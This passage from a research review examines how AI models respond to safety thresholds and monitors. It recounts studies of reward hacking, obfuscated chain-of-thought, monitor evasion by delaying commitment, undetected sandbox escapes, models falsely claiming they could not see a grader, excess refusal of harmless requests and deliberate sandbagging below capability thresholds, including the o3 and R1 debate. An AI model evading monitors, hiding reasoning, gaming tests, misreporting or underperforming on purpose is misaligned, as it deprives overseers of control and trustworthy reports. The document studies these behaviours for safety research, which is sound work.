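Graded scores may help a model learn safe behaviour when it has little to gain from evading the monitor. *InvThink* (Kim, Kim et al., 2025) trained Qwen3-8B to list possible harms before answering, then used GRPO to reward safe answers. It compared rewards from OpenAI's Moderation API, which gives continuous risk scores, with rewards from WildGuard, which only labels an answer harmful or harmless. On a benchmark of unethical requests in law, finance and medicine, language-model judges rated the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5. The average was 1.22 after training with the continuous scores and 1.62 with the labels, although WildGuard is the better classifier on its own.

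Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to GRPO having to rank answers. They sampled four answers to each prompt. If 90% of answers are harmless and the labels are independent, all four get the same label about two thirds of the time, and the model learns nothing from those prompts. Continuous scores would still separate the answers. The explanation is plausible, but the two classifiers differ in other ways, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of grading.

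The reward also depended only on safety, so there was no task reward that could encourage harmful answers. The model could still get a low risk score by refusing too much. After training with the continuous scores, it refused 36% of harmless requests in a test designed to provoke unnecessary refusals. Subtracting 0.3 from the reward for such refusals lowered the rate only to 32%.

A study by Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, combines a threshold with a graded penalty. A cost model scores each answer from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe), and training maximises:

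average helpfulness − λ · max(average cost − threshold, 0)

The penalty is zero when the average cost of a batch is at or below the threshold, and above it grows in proportion to the excess. With the penalty weight λ fixed at 30, all the plotted answers scored in the safe region, including answers to jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request as an innocent one. But many of them had low helpfulness scores, because the heavy penalty suppressed safe and useful answers near the boundary. With λ varying between 3 and 10, many answers to jailbreak prompts remained in the unsafe region.

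Pandit and colleagues also compared their penalty with an earlier method, Safe RLHF, which applies a graded penalty on both sides of the threshold and adjusts its weight during training. Both methods used the same cost model. People rated 75.3% of answers safe with the earlier penalty and 93.6% with the new one, and the share rated both safe and helpful rose from 65.6% to 90.3%. These results favour a penalty that switches off below the threshold, though part of the gain may come from keeping the penalty's weight fixed.

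Human ratings matter here because the cost model that trained the policy also defines the "safe region". In a separate check of 1,000 answers from the new method, the cost model passed 898, and people judged 56 of those unsafe, or about 6%. It passed 786 answers from Safe RLHF, which had not trained against this cost model, and people judged 72 of those unsafe, or about 9%. This check shows no sign that the model trained with the new method learned to get harmful answers past the cost model, although it also produced fewer harmful answers to begin with.

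### No direct test of bunching

None of these experiments tests whether scores gather just below a threshold. Wong and colleagues report how often models hacked, how accurate the monitors were and how far the activations drifted, but they don't compare the distributions of scores under different thresholds. Pandit and colleagues plot individual scores, but their penalty depends on the average of a batch. If half the answers score 0 and half score 0.9, the average is 0.45, so a threshold of 0.5 triggers no penalty even though no answer scores close to 0.5.

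The coding experiments come close to the needed test because they include fixed penalties at probe thresholds of 0.29, 0.48 and 0.85. Plotting the hacks' final scores for each threshold would show whether any peak in the scores moves with the threshold, and the graded runs would provide a comparison.

The biography task is a more promising place to look for bunching, because each additional invented claim can earn more reward, up to the limit of 15. If the monitor's score also rises with each invented claim, the highest-reward paragraph would contain as many as the threshold allows. The existing probe tracks invented claims too poorly for this test, and a judge's whole-number ratings are coarse. A monitor that counted unsupported claims would allow a clearer test. Researchers could raise its threshold from, say, three claims to six and see whether the number of invented claims rose too.

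## What happens when the monitor reads the model's reasoning?

In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that penalising a model for suspicious reasoning can remove the visible signs of reward hacking faster than it removes the hacking itself (recounted in Zhou and Tao, 2026, *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*). *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a 2025 research note (CoT means chain of thought), reports that the model kept misbehaving in ways the monitor could not detect, and that the OpenAI researchers advised against training reasoning to look good.

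Zhou and Tao trained models against a monitor that measures how early in its reasoning a model settles on an answer. The monitor's median score ended at zero in all six runs, although the share of programs that were hacks ranged from 9% to 94%.

### Measuring how early a model settles on its answer

The researchers used GRPO to train Llama 3.1 8B on short Python problems. Each prompt shows one test, and the reward depends almost entirely on whether the program passes it. Each problem also has two hidden tests that don't affect the reward. A program counts as a hack if it passes the visible test but fails at least one hidden test. The usual hack is to hard-code the answer to the visible test. For example, if the test checks that a function returns 12 for the input 3, the model can write a function that always returns 12.

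A model can write a hard-coded answer immediately, whereas a general solution usually takes some working out. The monitor relies on this difference:

1. Cut off the model's written reasoning after 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% of its length.
2. At each cut, give the shortened reasoning to a frozen copy of the model and make it answer at once, four times.
3. Find the share of those answers that match the program the model eventually wrote, ignoring differences in spacing.
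4. Average the five shares, with more weight on the middle cuts than on the outer ones.

If all 20 forced answers match, the score is 1. If none match at the first two cuts, half match at the third and all match at the last two, the score is 0.5. A version of the monitor that needs less compute uses only the cut at 25%.

Zhou and Tao first tested the monitors on 256 programs from an unmonitored run, half of them hacks. The five-cut version scored a random hack higher than a random program that passed the hidden tests about 75% of the time, and the one-cut version did so about 73% of the time. An LLM judge did no better than chance, because it gave nearly every program a high score (0.96 on average for hacks and 0.95 for the rest), so they didn't train against it.

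### The same median, very different behaviour

The researchers trained three models against each version of the monitor. The three runs differed only in their random seeds, which set the initial values of the trained weights and the sampling of answers. After 120 steps, they sampled 128 programs from each model. The table shows the scores that the training penalised, except in the unmonitored run, where they calculated the five-cut score afterwards.

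| Training | Median score | Hacks | Passed all tests | Failed the visible test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 1 | 98% | 0% | 2% |
| Five cuts, first seed | 0 | 16% | 42% | 42% |
| Five cuts, second seed | 0 | 94% | 1% | 5% |
| Five cuts, third seed | 0 | 88% | 3% | 9% |
| One cut, first seed | 0 | 93% | 1% | 6% |
| One cut, second seed | 0 | 13% | 30% | 56% |
| One cut, third seed | 0 | 9% | 34% | 56% |

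Under both versions, changing only the seed could turn a model that hacked occasionally into one that hacked almost all the time. The average scores were no more informative than the medians. With one cut, the run with the most hacks (93%) had the lowest average score, 0.02, compared with 0.13 and 0.15 in the other two runs.

The models that hacked most had learned to delay their answers. In one run, all 128 responses opened with the same sentence about carefully reading the test cases, and 119 of the 120 hacks hard-coded the visible test. In another, every response opened by describing the function definition. A median of 0 in the five-cut version means that, for at least half of the programs, none of the 20 forced answers matched, even after 90% of the reasoning. The format rules made delaying easier by requiring at least 40 words of reasoning, which the model could fill with generic planning.

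Delay doesn't explain everything. In the five-cut run with 88% hacks, most of the hacks were not hard-coded tests, and Zhou and Tao could not say what they were. An honest program can also score zero because the forced answers must match it almost character for character, and a general solution can be written in many more equivalent ways than a short hard-coded answer.

The three runs with less hacking preserved some honest work. Between 70% and 79% of the programs that passed the visible test also passed the hidden ones. Zhou and Tao read 90 of the programs that failed the visible test and judged 88 to be genuine attempts with mistakes. But these models might have started hacking more if training had continued. The unmonitored run switched to near-constant hacking at step 54, while one of the penalised runs did so only at step 96.

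### Why this penalty pushes scores to the floor

The training penalised each program according to how its score compared with the other scores in its group of eight:

z = (score − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

The penalty equals z if z is positive, and zero otherwise. A smaller group of four invented programs shows the consequence:

| Program | Score in group A | Score in group B | Penalty in either group |
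|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 0.09 | 1.34 |
| Second | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.45 |
| Third | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Fourth | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0 |

A fixed threshold of 0.5 would flag three programs in group A and none in group B. The group-relative penalty treats the two groups identically, so it keeps favouring later commitment however low the scores already are. No fixed score makes a program safe from the penalty, so scores have no threshold to bunch below.

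The penalty disappears only when all the programs in a group have the same score. In principle, they could all score 1, but if one of eight programs then slipped to 0.9, it would receive no penalty and the other seven would each be penalised 0.38, so training would favour the lower score. If all eight scored 0 and one rose to 0.1, only that program would be penalised, by 2.65. Scores can therefore settle at 0 much more easily than at 1.

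Zhou and Tao acknowledge that their set-up made a score near zero easy to reach. Their main finding is that near-zero scores occurred with both a little hacking and a lot. They couldn't have detected the hacking from the size of the penalties either, which averaged between 0.17 and 0.26 in every run because rescaling within the group removes any information about how high the scores are.

### A probe read in the wrong place

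The researchers also trained three models against an activation probe, and all three ended up hacking in 95% to 97% of their programs. The probe's score was about 0.000000001 throughout. It was already that low at the first recorded step, before the models could have learned to evade anything, so the low score is not evidence that they learned to evade the probe.

The probe's penalty couldn't separate one program from another because the researchers had validated the probe at a different position from the one used in training. They validated it on the activations at the end of the program, where it gave hacks an average score of 0.80 and other programs 0.46. During training, the software added a question about whether the model had responded truthfully, followed by the answer "Yes", and read the probe after that. At this position, the probe scored almost everything at zero.

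When the researchers later read the probe at the end of the trained models' programs, its average scores were between 0.58 and 0.68, so these models had not learned to produce near-zero scores at the position where the probe worked. In the activation drift that Wong and colleagues observed under probe penalties, by contrast, training itself lowered the scores. A developer could catch such a fault by running a few known hacks through the training software before training and checking that they score high.

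The probe had almost no effect, so its three runs also help to show what happens without a monitor. Those three runs and the unmonitored run all ended in near-constant hacking, compared with three of the six runs that penalised early commitment. This difference could easily be luck, because even if the penalty had no effect, all three runs with less hacking would fall among the six penalised runs one time in six.

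The experiment can't show how often each outcome would occur, because it used only three seeds per monitor and one small model. It also used a very weak KL penalty (β = 0.0001). In earlier experiments with a similar set-up, which Zhou and Tao cite, hacking and evasion were common at that value, and honesty was more common when both the KL penalty and the detector's penalty were stronger.

### Penalising only the final output

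Following OpenAI's advice, a developer might leave the reasoning alone and penalise only what the model writes after it. In the experiments behind *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, this changed the reasoning anyway. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on puzzles with REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm that makes each sampled answer more or less probable in proportion to its reward. In some runs, they penalised a particular word in the final output:

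reward = task reward − min(cost per mention × number of mentions, maximum penalty)

Suppose each mention of a word adds 0.1 to the penalty, up to a maximum of 0.5. Five mentions and fifty then receive the same penalty, but going from one mention to none still reduces the penalty by 0.1. Unlike a threshold, this rule penalizes even the first mention, so if the word doesn't help the model earn the task reward, the model gets the most reward by never using it.

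In the first experiment, the model had to work out which objects activate a detector, and the researchers penalised it for using the word "detector" in its final explanation. The word also became rarer in the model's reasoning, and in some runs it disappeared.

In the second experiment, the researchers gave the model a computer terminal and a grid puzzle that it could not solve honestly, because they had altered the stored answer. To pass, it had to read the answer from the checking program's file or change that program. When the researchers penalised the phrase "ground truth" in the output, the phrase almost vanished from the reasoning too, with no loss of performance. The model still read the answer from a variable called GROUND_TRUTH, but usually called it "the answer".

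A change of vocabulary like this would hardly mislead a human reader. In the third experiment, the researchers therefore used GPT-4.1 mini as a judge and penalised any explanation that talked about reading the checking program. The judge saw neither the reasoning nor the commands. In many responses, the trained model claimed that it couldn't see the checking program's code, although it read that code in the same turn.

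| Measure | Without penalty | With judge penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles passed | 93.8% | 82.6% |
| Judge's score for talk of reading the checker, in the reasoning | about 0.32 | about 0.13 |

The pass rate is also a rough measure of cheating, since an honest solution would fail. By that measure, cheating fell by about an eighth, while the judge's score for the reasoning fell by more than half. The model therefore mostly changed what it wrote about its cheating.

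The researchers suggest two causes. First, the same weights produce both the reasoning and the output, so a habit of avoiding a subject in one may carry over to the other. Second, the reasoning comes before the output and influences it, so if leaving the checking program out of the reasoning makes an acceptable explanation more likely, training will reinforce that reasoning too.

To test the first explanation, the researchers trained one model to write the reasoning and another to write the output. This sometimes preserved the word "detector" in the reasoning, but results varied a lot between runs. In the discussion below the note, they also proposed applying the output penalty only when updating the probabilities of the output. If a correct answer earns 1 point and its explanation loses 0.5, training would reinforce the reasoning with the full 1 point and the explanation with the remaining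 0.5. This should stop the penalty from directly rewarding uninformative reasoning, but the reasoning could still become less informative because the same weights produce both.

One critic in that discussion objected that the experiment was artificial because the cheat needed little or no reasoning, there was only one task, and cheating was the only way to earn the task reward. The researchers had also hidden the commands from the judge, so the model could satisfy it by changing only the explanation. The critic added that the fall in the pass rate might mean that hiding the cheating hurt the model's performance, or that the penalty had partly worked.

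In reply, the researchers reported a run with 40,000 training episodes instead of 10,000. The judge's score for the reasoning fell to 0.05, and the pass rate was 87%. The drawback seems to shrink with more training, although this was a single run. Other commenters expected the effect to be weaker in larger models, which may distinguish more clearly between reasoning and final output. The note didn't test larger models. Later work by Mitrani Hadida and colleagues (2026), which Zhou and Tao cite, found that the habit can carry over to tasks outside the training.

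### How much pressure does it take?

Some rewards that affect a model's reasoning still leave it useful to a monitor. Zhou and Tao cite two studies that help identify the harmful conditions. MacDermott and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning under Pressure*, found that training a model to defeat a monitor made its reasoning less informative, even after they controlled for task accuracy. The control matters because a model that had become worse at the task might also write more confused reasoning. Kaufmann and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-Conflict*, found that unwanted behaviour can persist without any mention in the reasoning when the reward for the reasoning conflicts with the reward for the result. In the puzzle experiment, for instance, the model earned reward for cheating but not for talking about it.

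OpenAI provides some evidence from much larger models in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*. It has a policy against grading reasoning, but discovered that it had accidentally done so in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear loss of monitorability, which is how well a monitor can tell what a model is doing from its reasoning or actions. OpenAI couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it kept the policy because it expects that enough pressure on the reasoning would eventually cause harm.

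The damage may be partly reversible. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) add a later stage of training that rewards reasoning for making the model's own output easier to predict. This stage doesn't use a monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to evade. It improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning they had deliberately degraded, one of them by training it against a monitor.

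### Reasoning monitors in late 2026

A reasoning monitor can also give low scores to a model that was not trained against it, if the model writes down little of its reasoning. In July 2026, Help Net Security reported in *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested five models and seen all of them cheat. The cheating often did not appear in the models' reasoning, and some models wrote hardly any reasoning for the step where they cheated.

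By December, AISI was warning in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make monitoring possible were weakening. Its technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some were weakening faster than AISI had expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 gives some of the figures in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for the models AISI had tested earlier was about 6 minutes.

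Models have also become better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. OpenAI tested this by telling models to change their reasoning in specified ways. For reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking complied 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%, as Financial Express reports in *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. When OpenAI told Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning, Astra sometimes wrote much less of it. Some of its successful simulated attacks contained no written reasoning at all, so a reasoning monitor would have had nothing to score.

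These tests measure what a model can do when someone instructs it or tells it about the monitor. They don't show how often it would hide its reasoning in ordinary use, and AISI gives no figure for that. AISI also found that recent models struggle to keep specified content out of reasoning tens of thousands of words long.

Some of the decline comes from ordinary progress in training. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that models which predict text better before reinforcement learning can also solve more without written reasoning, and that some changes in architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its reasoning. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they expect reasoning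 to become harder to monitor as models improve. A monitor could therefore become less useful even if the developer never trains against it.

Monitors that read only a model's actions cannot yet fully replace those that read its reasoning. AISI asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes (environments that restrict what a program can reach) while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 without its safeguards escaped undetected in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of all test runs, so about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

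Reading the reasoning still helps in many cases. In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI took part in an unauthorised hacking incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026), OpenAI has said that its reasoning monitor would probably have caught the activity if it had been running. Davies and Bearman want developers to publish how many harmful actions their monitors miss, and how much better a monitor performs when it can read the reasoning as well as the actions. They audited OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and found that each had published some, but not all, of the five recommended indicators.

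## Do models underperform to stay below a capability threshold?

Some models answer less accurately when they read that a high score will bring restrictions. However, most published accuracies are far above or far below the stated threshold, and researchers disagree about why the models underperform.

### The 50% test

Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, introduced the standard test in December 2024. Their paper, "Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming", uses "scheming" to mean covertly pursuing goals that the developers did not intend. The test has four steps:

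1. The model receives a set of arithmetic questions and a documentation file.
2. According to the file, developers will not deploy a model that scores above 50%. They will instead put it through unlearning, which is training that removes its knowledge of arithmetic.
3. In a second version, the same consequences follow from a score below 50%, so high scores are safe.
4. The researchers compare the model's accuracy in the two versions.

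In one version of the test, the prompt also gives the model a goal, such as advancing human progress through mathematics research. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) recounts that accuracy fell when high scores carried a penalty, and that the model wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. Apollo also ran the test without a goal, and several models still underperformed.

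Apollo Research's *More Capable Models Are Better At In-Context Scheming* (2025) extended its scheming tests to newer models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. More capable models schemed more on average, but results varied widely between tasks. Apollo regards the no-goal version of the 50% test as the set's only clean measure of a model's own tendencies, because the prompt gives the model nothing to pursue. For this test, it published how much each model underperformed instead of the model's accuracy in each version. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* later found that GPT-5 also underperformed to avoid losing capabilities it needed for a long-term goal, although it was deceptive less often than OpenAI's earlier o3.

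A fall in average accuracy can't show whether a model stayed just below the threshold. Suppose a model answers every question correctly when high scores are safe, but averages 90% when scores above 50% are penalised. It may have got a tenth of the questions wrong in every run, or every question wrong in a tenth of the runs. It may also have scored exactly 50% in a fifth of the runs and 100% in the rest, which would be near-threshold behaviour.

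### Accuracies beside the 50% line

*Finding Ceiling of Evaluation-Awareness* (Chaudhary, 2026) reports actual accuracies for three older models. The models first read a plain notice that a score above 50% would trigger unlearning. Another language model then rewrote the notice up to ten times to lower the models' accuracy, stopping early if accuracy fell below 50%. The rewritten notices described irreversible damage and included invented testimony from models that had supposedly lost their abilities.

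The table gives accuracy under the plain notice, followed by accuracy under the rewritten one.

| Task | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 99.7% → 26.5% | 97.8% → 4.0% | 93.8% → 8.3% |
| School maths problems | 94.5% → 17.5% | 93.8% → 39.8% | 93.7% → 23.2% |
| Science and technology exam questions | 80.8% → 57.3% | 78.8% → 68.2% | 72.2% → 33.3% |
| Programming | 86.6% → 86.6% | 87.8% → 54.9% | 86.0% → 0% |

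The plain notice lowered accuracy by at most 4.4 points compared with a version in which low scores triggered unlearning, and every result stayed well above 50%. Under the rewritten notices, eight of the twelve results fell below 50%, but none was between 40% and 50%.

The models scored much lower on arithmetic than they needed to. Random guessing would score 25% with four options per question and 10% with ten, so a model that scores 4% must usually know the right answer and avoid it. The rewriting stopped once a notice brought accuracy below 50%, so the low scores did not come from repeated rewriting to push accuracy even lower. But the rewriting model's task was to make the threat more persuasive, not to bring accuracy to just below the threshold.

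More recent models may not underperform on this test. When Apollo tested GPT-5.5 for OpenAI's system card, it answered every question correctly on both variants of the 50% test, whether or not high scores carried a penalty. GPT-5.5 was the first OpenAI model that did not underperform on any of Apollo's tests of this type.

### How precisely could a model aim?

The clearest example of a model using the threshold to choose its score is a DeepSeek-R1 transcript in *Why Did My Model Do That?* by Singh, Kroiz and colleagues. On a test with ten easy questions, R1 worked out every answer, noted that ten correct answers would put it above the threshold, calculated that it could get "at most 5 correct", and then considered which questions to get wrong. This is only one transcript, and the paper reports how often R1 underperformed but not how its scores were distributed.

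Models that plan to answer incorrectly sometimes still give the correct answer. Chaudhary looked at questions that each model had answered correctly when high scores were safe, and checked whether its reasoning under the rewritten notice showed an intention to underperform. The models planned a mistake but still answered correctly on 4% to 8% of these questions in arithmetic and 42% to 78% in exams. In one case, GPT-4o-mini wrote that it would choose a wrong answer of $25,300 to protect itself, then submitted the correct answer of $23,000.

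Failed attempts to write bugs may explain the results that ended slightly above 50%. GPT-4o-mini scored 54.9% on programming, but on 63% of the problems it could normally solve, it planned a bug and then submitted working code, so it was probably trying to score much lower.

A model that can't fully control its mistakes would need a margin of safety, just as outputs do when the monitor is noisy. Suppose the threshold is 50% on a ten-question test, and one planned mistake in four comes out correct by accident. A model that plans five mistakes will average more than six correct answers and usually exceed the threshold. To stay at or below 50% in 95% of runs, it would have to plan nine mistakes. Its average score would then be about 33%, which looks like gross underperformance even though the model would be aiming for the threshold as carefully as it could.

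One can also measure precision by asking a model for a particular score. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) first measures a model's normal accuracy on a general knowledge test, then requests lower accuracies and averages the distance between request and result:

average miss = sum of |actual accuracy − requested accuracy| ÷ number of requests

If a model that normally scores 80% is asked to score 30%, 50% and 70% and gets 36%, 49% and 72%, it misses its targets by an average of 3 percentage points. According to the 2026 edition, models that are better at reasoning and following instructions are more susceptible to this kind of prompt. The experiment measures how closely a model can hit a requested score and doesn't show that it would underperform without being asked.

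A model also has to understand what the test measures. The news site Forkast reports that GPT-5.6 tried to work out the purpose of one of Apollo's sandbagging tests and was completely wrong in about 70% of the samples the site describes. As a result, the model's strategies didn't work.

As with a monitor's threshold, changing the number in the notice would be a better way to test whether a model is aiming for a particular score than looking at any single average. Each run should include many questions, because a model that answers only one can only score 0% or 100%.

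### Instructions and anecdotes

Summerfield and colleagues at AISI compare research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. In their view, both fields relied too much on striking anecdotes, lacked proper controls and read human intentions into ambiguous behaviour. They object that researchers in an early sandbagging study prompted the model to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects. The model's low scores might show only that it followed instructions.

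Their criticism partly applies to the 50% test as well. When the prompt gives the model a goal and the file gives it a reason to underperform, the model has to choose between two cues from the researchers. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a model told to recommend one dessert, and also told that another is better, might waver in the same way, and no one would be alarmed. Apollo's no-goal version removes one of the cues, and reversing the penalty provides a control, but the model could still take the notice as an instruction.

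Other studies tell models more openly to underperform. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.3 70B this instruction for questions about hazardous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 58.6% to 15.6%. This shows that the model can hide what it knows when told to, but not that a capability threshold would lead it to do so.

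Chaudhary tried to rule out the possibility that the model was merely obeying a notice. The test took questions the model had deliberately got wrong and replaced its reasoning with its reasoning from the version in which high scores were safe. In 99.3% of 2,419 cases, the original reasoning mentioned underperforming and the swap restored the correct answer. However, the replacement reasoning had already led to the correct answer once. The result shows that the model's answer depends on its reasoning, but it would be the same whether the model was reasoning about how to obey a notice or how to protect itself.

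In *Propensities Please*, Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026) looked for models that hide unwanted aims when they suspect that someone is watching. They tested 13 open-weight reasoning models in scenarios with threats such as decommissioning or restriction, and none reliably behaved this way. Most models either refused to misbehave because it would be dishonest, or misbehaved even though they knew it was a test.

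The researchers instructed a model, Kimi K2.6, to pursue a hidden goal. They gave it ordinary data-analysis questions with and without a note saying that high performance would count as a sign of dangerous ability. Kimi underperformed on 43% of the questions with the note and on none without it. When it expressed doubt about the note in its reasoning, it nearly always answered properly. After the researchers trained it on invented documents that made the note more believable, it underperformed on 96%.

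The prompt gave Kimi its motive to underperform, so these figures can't show how often models would do so unprompted. They do suggest that a model may ignore a threshold because it doesn't believe in the consequences. A low rate of sandbagging on an obviously artificial test therefore provides only limited reassurance.

### The dispute over o3 and R1

In 2026, Singh and colleagues investigated why R1 and o3 underperform on a version of the no-goal test. R1 underperformed in 60.5% of runs and o3 in 31.6%. When the researchers reversed the penalty so that it applied to low scores instead of high ones, R1 underperformed in only about 1% of runs.

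R1's reasoning showed a lot of confusion about what the user wanted. According to the prompt, the user wanted to find out whether R1 could be deployed, and the file ruled out deployment for models that scored above 50%. R1 sometimes concluded that its task was to become deployable and that it should therefore answer badly.

To test this explanation, Singh and colleagues tried to clarify the user's wishes without telling the model to do well. One change removed the sentence about deployment from the prompt, lengthened the documentation and marked the section about consequences as meant only for developers. The other moved that section into a record of deleted text, with a comment that the policy still applied but that models were not supposed to see it. With these clarifications, underperformance fell to 4.2% for R1 and to zero for o3, and they concluded that confusion explained nearly all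 of the underperformance.

Bronson Schoen of Apollo, who had worked on earlier tests of o3, disputed the conclusion about that model in a public exchange with one of the post's authors. He argued that if o3 were merely treating the notice as an instruction, it would underperform whatever the stated consequence was. But it didn't underperform when a score above 50% meant only that it would lose points or that someone would update a spreadsheet. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) describes o3's underperformance as at least partly motivated by the consequences for its deployment or abilities.

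The post's author replied that the prompt might explain this difference. A prompt that mentions deployment conflicts only with a notice about deployment, so a confused model would react to that notice and ignore the spreadsheet. Schoen then gave results for prompts that didn't mention deployment:

| Prompt | Consequence of a high score | Change in o3's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | no deployment, and unlearning | −10.6 points |
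| Describes a capability test | no deployment, and unlearning | −9.9 points |
| Capability test, asks for maximum performance | no deployment | −5.1 points |
| Capability test, asks for maximum performance | unlearning | −14.4 points |

All four falls were statistically significant. Schoen found no significant fall across seven prompts for any of four control consequences, which included stricter or looser EU regulation.

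The post's author accepted that these results answered the objection about the prompt, and regretted writing that confusion fully explained both models' behaviour. The author had always been less sure about o3, because OpenAI doesn't publish its full reasoning, and agreed that o3 might respond to deployment consequences to some extent. The other side conceded that o3 might have taken the words "for devs only" as an instruction to ignore the penalty.

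Schoen accepted that confusion could explain o3's behaviour in the post's version of the test, and that adding enough instructions makes the underperformance disappear. But Schoen claimed only that some of o3's underperformance comes from a wish to avoid the consequences, and warned that researchers can almost always find a wording change that removes a bad behaviour. The post's author replied that they had not searched for one, because they had designed both changes for R1 and applied them to o3 without adjustment.

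The control consequences are strong evidence that o3 responds to what will happen to it, not just to the presence of a threshold. They can't show whether o3 wants to avoid unlearning for its own sake or assumes that the user would prefer a deployable model. Confusion remains the better-supported explanation for R1, since its full reasoning is available and fits the effect of the clarifications. The post's author agreed that the control consequences would be worth testing on R1 too.

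These results do not show that o3 scored just below the 50% threshold. If it normally answers nearly every question correctly, an average fall of 5 to 14 points leaves it far above 50%. Only the scores of individual runs could show whether some landed just below the threshold.

### What reinforcement learning contributes

A model that has learned to look for clues about how a task is graded might pay more attention to a notice about scores. Schoen and Nitishinskaya call reasoning about grading or oversight from outside the scenario "metagaming". They found that it increased during a part of o3's reinforcement learning that aimed only to improve its capabilities. This part came before any safety training and included no tests of alignment. On the 50% test, reasoning about being evaluated increased when high scores carried the penalty, but hardly at all when low scores did.

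Underperformance did not become common at this stage, however:

| 50% test without a goal | Late in capability training | Released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Samples with metagaming | 23.5% | 54.5% |
| Samples in which the model underperformed | 1.7% | 10.8% |

Most of the increase in underperformance therefore came between the end of this training and release, a period that included safety training. In the exchange about o3, Schoen added that before safety training the model underperformed in some transcripts but not others, with no clear link to the consequences. Over the same period, however, misconduct on a test of whether o3 would falsify records fell from 95.2% to 0.7%.

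These figures don't show which part of the later training made the difference. Safety training might have made o3 more attentive to consequences, or further changes might have made it more consistent in general. Comparing the model before and after each training stage would help separate these explanations.

Reinforcement learning could also produce the confusion seen in R1. *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?*, a follow-up to the work on R1, suggests that details in a training task usually matter for solving it. A model may therefore learn to treat any surprising document, including a notice about unlearning, as part of its instructions.

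More direct evidence about grading comes from Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents about coding style. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way to write a loop in Python) and the user prefers ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. The measure is the difference between the copies:

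grader gap = share of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − share when the grader prefers loops

If the first copy uses comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points towards the grader's preference. A model that ignored both preferences would have a gap of zero.

Højmark and colleagues applied this method to successive versions of o3 from a training run without safety training. The gap tended to grow from the early versions to the late ones, while preferences between users, developers and a fictional EU law changed much less. The late version's honesty also depended more on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task. To check the method, they measured a version of gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to reward hack. Its average gap for comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

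The late version also sometimes responded to a grader mentioned in the prompt. In one example, a user asked for a random odd number, a stray block of data described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

This tendency could lead to either result on the 50% test. A model should ignore the notice and do well if it expects the grader to reward correct answers, but underperform if it takes the notice as a description of how the grader works. Højmark and colleagues didn't test a capability threshold, so the link between siding with the grader and staying below one is still a hypothesis.

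### A threshold in the prompt or in the reward

In the 50% tests, nobody carries out the threat, so the model is neither penalised for scoring 100% nor rewarded for scoring 49%. Any underperformance must therefore come from habits it acquired earlier. In the monitor experiments, by contrast, crossing the threshold lowers the model's reward. None of the capability studies above included a threshold in the training reward.

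The formula for the optimal policy predicts the result of such an experiment. Suppose a model answers ten questions per run and normally has a 90% chance of getting each one right. Training then penalises every run with more than five correct answers and rewards all other runs equally. With a monitor, equal rewards below the threshold gave no peak unless the original scores already had one. Here, the original scores within the permitted range already peak at five, because a capable model rarely gets five questions wrong and even more rarely gets six wrong. If the penalty is strong enough to eliminate the penalised runs, about 91% of the remaining runs have exactly five correct answers.

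Bunching should therefore be easier to produce with a capability threshold than with many monitors, since a model that stays close to the threshold also stays close to its normal behaviour. Training might still take a long time to produce it, because the original model would score five or lower in only about one run in 600, and most groups of sampled runs would contain no example to reinforce. A notice in the prompt could speed this up by making deliberate mistakes more common from the start. Researchers could separate the notice's effect from that of the reward by training one model with the notice and another without it.

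## Can evaluators detect or undo deliberate underperformance?

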